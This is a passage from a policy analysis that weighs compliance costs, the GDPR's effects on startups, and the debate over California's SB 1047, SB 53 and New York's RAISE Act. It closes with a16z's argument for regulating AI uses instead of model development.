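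A revenue threshold also has a weakness, because revenue is a poor indicator of what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train a highly dangerous model and still escape most duties. Legislators who exempt such a company accept some extra risk to protect competition.

### Compliance costs beside training costs

The most detailed estimate for frontier rules comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance, and it wrote the memo to persuade European negotiators that they could afford stricter rules. It priced Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under discussion. The estimate has three parts for a model trained with 10^24 operations:

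- about €362,500 for five extra staff working on internal evaluations for three months, at San Francisco salaries
- about €101,000 for an outside evaluation
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The Future Society assumed that evaluations would take longer for larger models. The table shows the resulting totals alongside the organization's estimates of what a company must invest to build each model.

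| Training operations | Investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The table gives both sides some support. Investment rises about 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. The burden is therefore mostly fixed and falls hardest on the smallest developer, as Perault says. But even that developer would pay little more than 1 percent of its investment.

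Several of The Future Society's choices keep the percentages low. It counted the full purchase price of the chips as investment in one model, although a developer can reuse them for the next. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros. At €40 million, compliance would come to about 2.5 percent instead of 0.42 percent. The estimate also assumes that each company already has a team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses, as the established laboratories did, but a newcomer would have to build one. The figures are for one model, so a developer that releases several a year would pay several times.

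These corrections matter less at higher thresholds. If The Future Society had underestimated compliance costs by a factor of ten, they would equal 13 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations, a serious barrier, but only 0.7 percent at 10^26, where the California and New York laws begin to apply. According to a statement in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the companies the bill covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training their most advanced models.

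Staff time may be a better measure than money for a well-funded company with few employees. The five evaluators in The Future Society's estimate amount to 1.25 person-years of work, which is 2.5 percent of a year's labour at a laboratory of 50 people and 0.025 percent at one of 5,000. Perault's point about scarce staff therefore holds even where the financial cost is trivial, though losing 2.5 percent of its labour would rarely decide whether a company survives.

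Delaying a model's release could cost a developer far more than paperwork. If a developer has put €2 billion into a model and could earn 10 percent a year on that money elsewhere, each month of waiting costs it about €17 million, more than ten times The Future Society's estimate of total compliance costs. This cost grows with the investment, so it isn't proportionally higher for small developers, but a startup with a year's cash left is less able to wait. The cost of delay is a much stronger reason to worry about requiring audits or official permission before release than about requiring developers to publish a safety plan.

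Estimates for the rules that legislators passed are rougher. The EU's code of practice contains no cost figure, only a statement that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The same article cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 upfront and $100,000 a year afterwards. That estimate doesn't cover frontier models. It is for "high-risk" systems, a separate category in the AI Act that covers uses such as hiring.

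In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) warned that AI rules could cost billions of dollars across the economy. He drew on amendments to California's consumer privacy law and on rules under President Biden's executive order. The privacy law covers many ordinary businesses, so a total based on it is a poor guide to the cost of a duty on a handful of AI developers.

Only a rough comparison is possible for SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Future Society's highest figure, about $1.5 million, would be 0.3 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line in either state. That may be too high for California, where the law requires no outside audit, and too low for a company that has to build a safety team from nothing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch". Fines are separate from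 compliance costs, since a company that complies pays none. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York's legislators cut the state's maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The direct cost is low partly because the largest developers already do much of what the laws require. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. An established laboratory may therefore spend almost nothing extra, while a newcomer that grows past the threshold has to build its compliance system from scratch. Salop and Scheffman would expect a large company to gain from a rule in this situation,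 though the amounts here are small.

### What an exemption does not remove

An exempt company may still have an incentive to stay small to avoid what Frazier called "regulatory hell". This incentive almost disappears when the revenue threshold is high. Suppose compliance costs $1.5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. It then needs $7.5 million in additional revenue to cover the cost. With a $500 million threshold, only a company that expects to end up between $500 million and $507.5 million would do better by staying below it. With Colorado's proposed $5 million threshold, a company would have to grow to $12.5 million, two and a half times the threshold, before crossing it paid off.

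Suppliers and customers can also impose duties on companies that the law does not cover. New York's law does not apply to firms that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But a frontier developer could require its customers by contract to monitor for misuse, and a bank might demand a safety framework from every AI vendor because the largest ones have published theirs. A legal exemption does not prevent customers from preferring suppliers with more paperwork. Higher prices are less of a concern, because a cost of 0.3 percent of a supplier's revenue would add very little to customers' bills.

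a16z complains most often about the patchwork of state laws. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 and over 1,500 more by March 2026, in 45 states. Even if a startup is exempt from a law, it has to work that out, and Perault thinks this legal assessment alone is hard for companies without lawyers. As an example of how state rules can differ, Frazier described an auditor who qualifies in Washington but not in New York.

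These counts overstate the problem for frontier developers, because most bills never become law and many cover other uses of AI. New York's legislators also brought their law closer to California's. Both laws use the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some of New York's other provisions as a marked departure. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* argues that companies are unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states, so SB 53 in effect sets a national standard. That would keep down the cost of complying with differing state laws, but it would also let one state decide for the rest, which is a16z's constitutional objection.

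The EU's rules leave smaller developers more exposed because the AI Act's 10^25 threshold has no accompanying revenue test. The drafters of the code of practice expected its safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at a time, according to a policy brief from the think tank interface, but about 33 models were already above the threshold. The two figures could be compatible if each company had several models, but a threshold this low is likely to cover some developers that are not large companies.

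Even when a law's text is clear, startup investors face uncertainty because they care about the rules in five or ten years, and legislators can lower a threshold or add a duty by then. New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules. The possibility of new rules can make an investment less attractive before it costs anyone anything, and European experience suggests that this effect can be large.

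### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, restricts how companies may use personal data. Regulators can fine violators up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Economists have studied the GDPR closely because it put new duties on almost every digital business serving Europeans, including very small ones.

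Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman examined venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019, using two commercial databases. They compared the change in Europe with the change in the United States so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. After the GDPR, European ventures closed 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The decline was largest in the first six months. Jia suggested that investors held back partly because regulators in different countries might enforce the law differently and nobody knew which compliance methods they would accept.

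A comparison of two continents can't rule out that something other than the GDPR held Europe back in 2018. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) therefore also compared industries that were more and less exposed to the GDPR within each continent. In the more exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2 percent relative to the others. American investors also led fewer rounds. These results make it more likely that the GDPR was responsible, but the data end in 2019 and don't show whether investment later recovered.

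*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by almost a million, or about 32 percent, between late 2017 and the end of 2018, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent. Of 650 German developers surveyed for the paper, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

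Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. The law therefore appears to have kept out future successes along with failures, which suggests that developers couldn't predict which apps would succeed. This fits a16z's view of startups, since venture investors don't know in advance which few of their companies will succeed either. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

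A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputed that the GDPR caused the exits. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time, and 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR and had been shrinking at a similar pace before. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16 percent over the year.

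The critique casts serious doubt on the figure for exits but less on the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a clean-up by Google can't explain. This still doesn't prove that the GDPR caused the fall, since entry began to drop in mid-2017, before the GDPR took effect, and the law affected app developers worldwide, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

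Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied another way a law can favour large companies. Websites use outside vendors to show advertisements, host videos and measure traffic. Johnson and colleagues repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17 percent. Websites had mostly kept the biggest vendors, above all Google and Facebook, and dropped smaller ones.

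By the end of 2018 both totals had returned to their earlier levels, but concentration in advertising, which had risen by 25.3 percent at first, was still 6.3 percent higher. Regulators had criticised advertising vendors most but had not yet fined any, so the totals may have recovered partly because websites learned that nobody was enforcing the law. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. It found cuts even at sites that served audiences outside the EU and did not have to comply.

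### How far this applies to frontier AI

The GDPR studies support a16z's general claim that a costly, unclear law can hurt young companies more than old ones. Their findings apply only partly to frontier AI laws, mainly because the GDPR covered tiny app developers, while the California and New York laws leave out nearly every startup. A one-person company with a free game had to update its privacy policy and its handling of user data in 2018, but it has no obligations under SB 53, even if the game runs on a frontier model.

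The GDPR also reduced what companies could earn. Among the German developers who relied on advertising, 38 percent told Janßen and colleagues that their revenue had fallen. The drop in new apps therefore reflects lost income as well as compliance work. A duty to publish a safety plan does not take away a comparable source of income. A law that made developers liable for misuse of their models, or discouraged them from releasing weights, would be closer to the GDPR in this respect.

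Two of the mechanisms could still hurt small firms that are exempt. Under the GDPR, websites dropped small vendors because they worried about their own legal risk, and businesses that buy AI services might do the same. Batikas and colleagues found that sites outside the law's reach also changed their behaviour, which suggests that a law can affect firms it doesn't cover. Unclear rules could also make investors wary of exempt startups, although less so when a startup is exempt by a wide margin. Both effects are likely to be smaller than under the GDPR, where buyers, vendors and startups all faced the threat of a fine.

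### The record since 2025

Data from 2025 and 2026 can't yet show whether these rules cost small firms more than large ones. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026), and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 there is less than a year of experience with one state law. Changes in AI funding over that period would not show whether the law did harm, because investors were putting large sums into AI for other reasons. Jia, Jin and Wagman's method is also hard to repeat, because the main developers serve the whole country, which leaves no unaffected group of American states for comparison.

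More specific evidence would be more useful than funding totals. If the revenue test discouraged growth, an unusual number of developers should have revenue just below $500 million. If the rules deterred entry, fewer new companies should train models above 10^26 operations than in the years before the rules, after adjusting for chip prices. If customers were passing duties down to exempt startups, those startups should be losing contracts because they lack safety documents that no law requires them to have.

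a16z would like more evidence too. Perault told the Technology Policy Institute that governments ought to check the AI Act's effects every six months but probably won't, and that even the GDPR had received relatively little study. Ramaswamy and Perault propose that state laws should come with cost estimates, reviews every six to twelve months, and a way for companies to report their compliance costs anonymously. They acknowledge that better records could help a well-designed law survive a court challenge as well as expose a bad one. a16z could supply some of this evidence itself, since its portfolio companies know what they have spent on compliance.

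## Was California's SB 1047 a danger to startups and open-source developers?

Under SB 1047, a company would have had no duties as a developer unless it spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model or, in the final version, more than $10 million on fine-tuning such a model. That excluded nearly every startup. The bill was a more serious problem for companies that release very large open-weight models, because they might have been sued over what other people did with them. The bill never became law, so economists can't measure its effects as they did the GDPR's. But opponents wrote their objections while legislators were still changing the bill, so each objection can be checked against the text at the time.

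### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, endorsed it. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, technology trade associations, venture investors and some of the largest AI developers. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta told legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned that the state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

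The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

The cost test would have mattered more as chips became cheaper. A developer renting Nvidia H100 chips, which can complete about 10^15 operations a second, might get 40 percent of that speed in practice. At that rate, training with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost more than $100 million only if the hourly price were above about $1.44. Below that price, the bill would not have covered a model just above the compute threshold.

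The developer of a covered model had to:

- before training, protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety and security protocol, leaving out sensitive details
- before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one
- every year, send the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor
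- report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

"Critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

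SB 1047 imposed every duty from publishing a safety plan to liability, but it did not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. The developer judged whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release it if it did. The Attorney General could challenge that judgement in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, before any damages.

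### Would developers have gone to prison?

In June 2024 Y Combinator and about 140 startups wrongly claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*). The bill then required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reached the same conclusion about California law and added that prosecutors seldom charge perjury because intent is hard to prove.

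Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument in its August 2 letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The firm argued that an officer would have to swear to the nature and size of harms that nobody knew how to predict. Lawyers would therefore tell startups to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. Ng (2024), in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, raised the same problem, pointing out that even leading researchers disagreed about what harms models might cause. The criticism was reasonable, because fear of prosecution can change how people fill in a form even if convictions are very unlikely.

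The amendments that Wiener announced on August 15 removed the perjury penalty. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill then created no new criminal liability. The Fund was one of the bill's sponsors, but Ng also acknowledged the change. He wrote in Time that some of the revisions had made the bill "less bad", though he still wanted Newsom to veto it.

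### Which startups would it have covered?

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups, including several of its own, had raised more than that to train models. But the bill counted only the computing power used to train a particular model, and startups also have to pay for staff, data and experiments. If the final training run can be as little as a tenth of a model's total cost, as Appenzeller and Perault estimated, a model with a $100 million run could cost $1 billion. Fei-Fei Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). It would have had to spend 43 percent of that on computing power for one model before the bill applied.

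Andreessen Horowitz also misread the thresholds. The limit for training a new model was 10^26 operations, which no released model had reached. A lower limit of 3 × 10^25 applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The firm wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded this lower limit: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. The bill's duties fell on "developers", which it defined as people who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing power. The firm wrongly claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way".

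The firm had found a real flaw, though, in how the bill treated fine-tuning costs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis, describes a version with a $100 million minimum for training but no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The threshold for fine-tuning was instead 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, too much for a small startup. But from 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could have lowered this threshold. Ng warned that small teams might then have to hire auditors. In August legislators answered this objection by adding a $10 million minimum that no agency could change.

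Andreessen Horowitz predicted that a growing number of startups would cross SB 1047's thresholds as technology improved. It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that would treat a modern smartphone as a supercomputer. Those controls were based only on computing speed. SB 1047 also set a minimum cost of $100 million, adjusted for inflation, so cheaper chips would have removed models from its scope. More companies would have come under the bill only if more of them had spent over that amount on a model.

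Wiener overstated his case too when he told the investors that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The bill did not exempt young companies without revenue, so the few startups with enough money to train a frontier model would have had the same duties as Google. SB 53 later exempted such companies from most of its duties through a revenue test.

Some provisions could have affected startups that only used covered models. The June version required developers to publish a uniform price schedule, which might have prevented special discounts for small customers. Legislators dropped the requirement after startups and larger companies complained. Andreessen Horowitz also feared that businesses would suddenly lose a model if the Attorney General obtained a court order to shut down or delete it. The August amendments removed explicit references to those remedies, but a court could still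 have ordered a developer to stop a practice that threatened irreparable harm.

Y Combinator also predicted that companies would leave California because those based elsewhere would not bear the bill's burden. Wiener replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. The final text does not contain that condition, and its definition of a developer doesn't mention California, so Y Combinator was wrong that moving would help a company. Andreessen Horowitz correctly noted that the bill lacked an explicit connection to California, which could have made it easier to challenge in court.

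### Who would answer for a modified model?

Y Combinator wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Li (2024, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*) objected that the bill would make the original developer liable along with the person who misused the model, although no developer can foresee every use. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb without its maker having any say.

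Critics were right that the bill made developers partly responsible for other people's actions. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from its model and from any "derivative", which could be a copy that someone else had modified. In the version of May 16, one company could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability, according to Brookings. Legislators then amended the bill so that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also counted as a developer. The original developer was still responsible for smaller changes, which can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Brookings cites evidence that a determined person could do this to a leading open-weight model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

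Opponents often exaggerated how much care the bill demanded. Some told legislators that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill originally required "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean certainty. In August legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, which courts have interpreted for centuries. Brookings judged that the new standard was probably less strict about safety but easier for developers to predict.

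A developer was also liable only if its model had made a real difference to the harm. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* stressed this point. If a criminal could have done the same damage with a search engine or a much weaker model, the developer would owe nothing. Ng's motor maker would not have been liable under such a rule, because bomb makers can easily get a motor elsewhere.

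Wiener argued that developers already faced a broader risk, because anyone harmed by a model can sue under existing law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That reply is weak for the harms the bill covered, since the victims of a biological weapon have no contract with the developer and their losses are not purely financial. But the firm was right that the bill would have created new liability. It would have let the Attorney General seek large penalties and cancelled contract terms that shifted liability to users.

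Wiener also wrongly claimed in July that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill as then written let the state sue a company for negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. In August, partly at the request of the AI company Anthropic, legislators limited the penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

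One of Ng's objections still applied after all of these changes. A jury might decide years later, when views about AI had shifted, that precautions which seemed sensible at the time of release had been unreasonable. This uncertainty would have affected every covered developer, but a closed developer could reduce it by monitoring users and fixing problems as they appeared, while an open-weight developer would have had to get its precautions right before release. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought compliance would remain "a significant burden" for open releases even after the amendments (Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*).

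The final wording also appears to contain a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards for $2.50 did not fit the definition. A court might still have decided that the original model had materially enabled the harm, so nobody releasing an open-weight model could have relied on the gap.

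### Would the bill have required a kill switch in open models?

Li wrote on August 6 that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, had pointed out in opposing an earlier version that a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded (AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*). If the bill had required developers to switch off those copies, it would have effectively banned open release above the threshold and given closed developers the kind of advantage that Salop and Scheffman described.

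The wording of the shutdown requirement changed twice. Early versions clearly limited it to models under the developer's control, according to Brookings, so the AI Alliance's objection was mistaken. A June amendment made the text less clear by requiring developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the control condition applied only to derivatives. On a literal reading, a developer had to be able to stop the covered model wherever it was running.

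Wiener's reading was still the more natural one, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer would be a derivative outside the developer's control. But he was wrong to tell the investors on July 1 that the amendment had made this "crystal clear". He repeated the claim on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California. Li's objection had some basis when she made it, but the final amendments later in August removed that basis by adding "controlled by a developer" to the phrase about covered models.

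Andreessen Horowitz also argued that every new model would need a kill switch, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. It added that hackers could exploit the switch. But developers can estimate training compute in advance, as Heim and Koessler explained. For a closed model, the switch could be little more than a reliable way to turn off the servers.

In June a group of opponents called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today’s frontier" (International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024)). The kill switch would not have had that effect, but liability might have, if companies had decided that releasing the weights of their best models was too risky. Meta, whose largest open-weight model had already taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train, would probably have faced that choice first.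 Volunteers and university researchers would have had no duties under the bill, and Li accepted that academic models were below the threshold. But if companies had withheld their weights, volunteers and researchers would have had fewer powerful models to study and adapt.

### Could large companies have captured the regulator?

Ng thought the Frontier Model Division would be "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture". Under the June version of the bill, a five-member board would have overseen the division, which would have accredited auditors, charged developers fees and changed the compute thresholds. Companies that wanted to stifle open-source competition could have lobbied it for costlier requirements, and contributors without revenue could not have afforded their own lobbyists.

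The August amendments dropped the division and gave its main tasks to California's existing Government Operations Agency. The board grew to nine members, including one from the open-source community and one from the AI industry, and the final text barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The agency would still have updated the thresholds every year and written binding rules for auditors, so companies would still have had reason to lobby. Ng had identified an opportunity for capture, but he had no evidence that anyone planned to use it, and several of the companies with the most to gain were fighting the bill.

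Another clause, which received less attention, might have helped established developers without any lobbying. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether the developer's safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. The largest laboratories could have raised the legal standard for everyone by improving their own procedures. This would have been good for safety if the improvements worked, but a newcomer would have had to match them.

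### The votes and the veto

The Senate approved the first version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate grew even though the amendments weakened the bill, which suggests the campaign against it had some effect.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models based on their size and cost. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

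Newsom did not mention regulatory capture, startups or open-source software in his veto message. His main criticism conflicts with the Little Tech argument, because a law that covered dangerous models of every size would reach far more small companies than SB 1047 did. He also rejected the views that there was no problem and that California had no role in solving it, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The message is therefore not evidence that the capture argument persuaded him, though opposition from a major Californian industry may have influenced him in ways he did not state publicly.

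Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on future rules. A year later he signed SB 53, which again used the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its duties were lighter, and a revenue test exempted smaller companies from most of them. He accepted a size-based test on those terms, so the severity of SB 1047 may have mattered more to him than his veto message suggests.

### What passed later

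New York's legislators took a similar path with the RAISE Act. The version they passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train models, and banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. She signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to change the threshold to $500 million in revenue, remove the ban and cut the fines. In return, they kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained a dedicated office to enforce the law.

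| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or $10 million in fine-tuning | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | The same as SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same as SB 53 |
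| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, and in more detail |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut down the model | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

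SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act dropped the duties that had most worried open-weight developers. Both laws let a company publish its weights without promising to control the copies, and neither makes it liable for what other people do with them.

The objections changed as the laws became lighter. In 2025 OpenAI told Newsom that AI companies should have to follow only federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might violate constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). The firm had already made the constitutional argument in its 2024 letter, alongside its warnings about startups and kill switches. That argument applies to light state laws as well as strict ones, so no change to the thresholds could have resolved it.

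California returned to auditing in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and gives it until January 1, 2028 to develop the criteria for choosing them. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. Unlike SB 53, neither law depends on a compute or revenue threshold, because the duties fall on the agency and the auditors.

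This approach addresses Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 complaint that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026 and relied on the agency to write rules for them in time. The new laws first establish who is qualified. They also give large developers a new reason to lobby, because criteria modelled on one company's methods could make verification cheap for that company and expensive for others.

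By December 2026 these laws were too new to provide much evidence about their effects, and California still had more than a year to write its criteria for auditors. Even a good first year under SB 53 would not prove the warnings about SB 1047 wrong, because SB 53 contains none of the liability, shutdown or audit duties that prompted them.

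## Should the law regulate uses of AI instead of its development?

Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. For most crimes committed with AI, punishing the person responsible works about as well as it does for crimes committed with other tools. It works much less well against the catastrophes that frontier laws address, which are rare disasters that a developer could have made less likely but whose damage it could never pay for.

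### What the investors propose

Perault points out that American law has no exception for AI, so anyone who uses a model to commit fraud or violate someone's civil rights is already breaking the law. He would have the government fund enforcement of existing law, for example by giving prosecutors technical training and helping agencies share information. He would add new laws only where evidence shows a risk and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including harm to competition.

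He cites the internet as a precedent. Congress helped it grow with a 1992 law that put no duties on the developers of TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data. The protocols behind websites and email were also unregulated, but people who used them to break the law were still held responsible. He argues that the law likewise punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but does not dictate how to make hammers.

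a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* develops this into ten principles. Under the most important one, courts would presume that a person who prompts a model is responsible for what it produces. A victim could overcome the presumption by showing that the developer was clearly at fault, for instance because it had designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm also suggests caps on damages, a time limit on lawsuits that starts when a product goes on sale, and a rule that each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault.

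The proposal would not give developers immunity. a16z would allow special rules where victims are vulnerable or the damage could spread across society. It would also accept a duty of care if developers were liable only for harms they could reasonably have anticipated and had meaningfully contributed to. But the proposal would reduce developers' current liability under tort law, the mostly judge-made law on compensation for injuries.

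### The case for waiting

The investors want to wait mainly because they think nobody can write a good rule against a harm that nobody understands yet. In the January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, three a16z executives argued that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. A law on development has to describe the system it covers, and AI still has no settled definition. In another a16z discussion, Guido Appenzeller called any such law passed today "a time bomb". The firm wants policymakers to wait until they reasonably understand marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools (a16z, in an article for Fortune).

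The weaknesses of compute thresholds provide some support for this view. Many were set before developers shifted towards heavier training in the later stages. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), they would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier.

General-purpose tools also have many uses, so a precaution that blocks a harmful use often blocks useful ones. a16z gives the example of an app that is designed to refuse requests for illegal content but that a persistent user eventually manipulates into producing it. To bring the risk close to zero, the provider might have to limit users to fixed prompts or block whole subjects.

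The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan favours frontier regulation but shares part of this concern. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. A company that had to pay for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit would release too little. It might, for example, withhold a model that finds software flaws even if the model would help defenders more than attackers.

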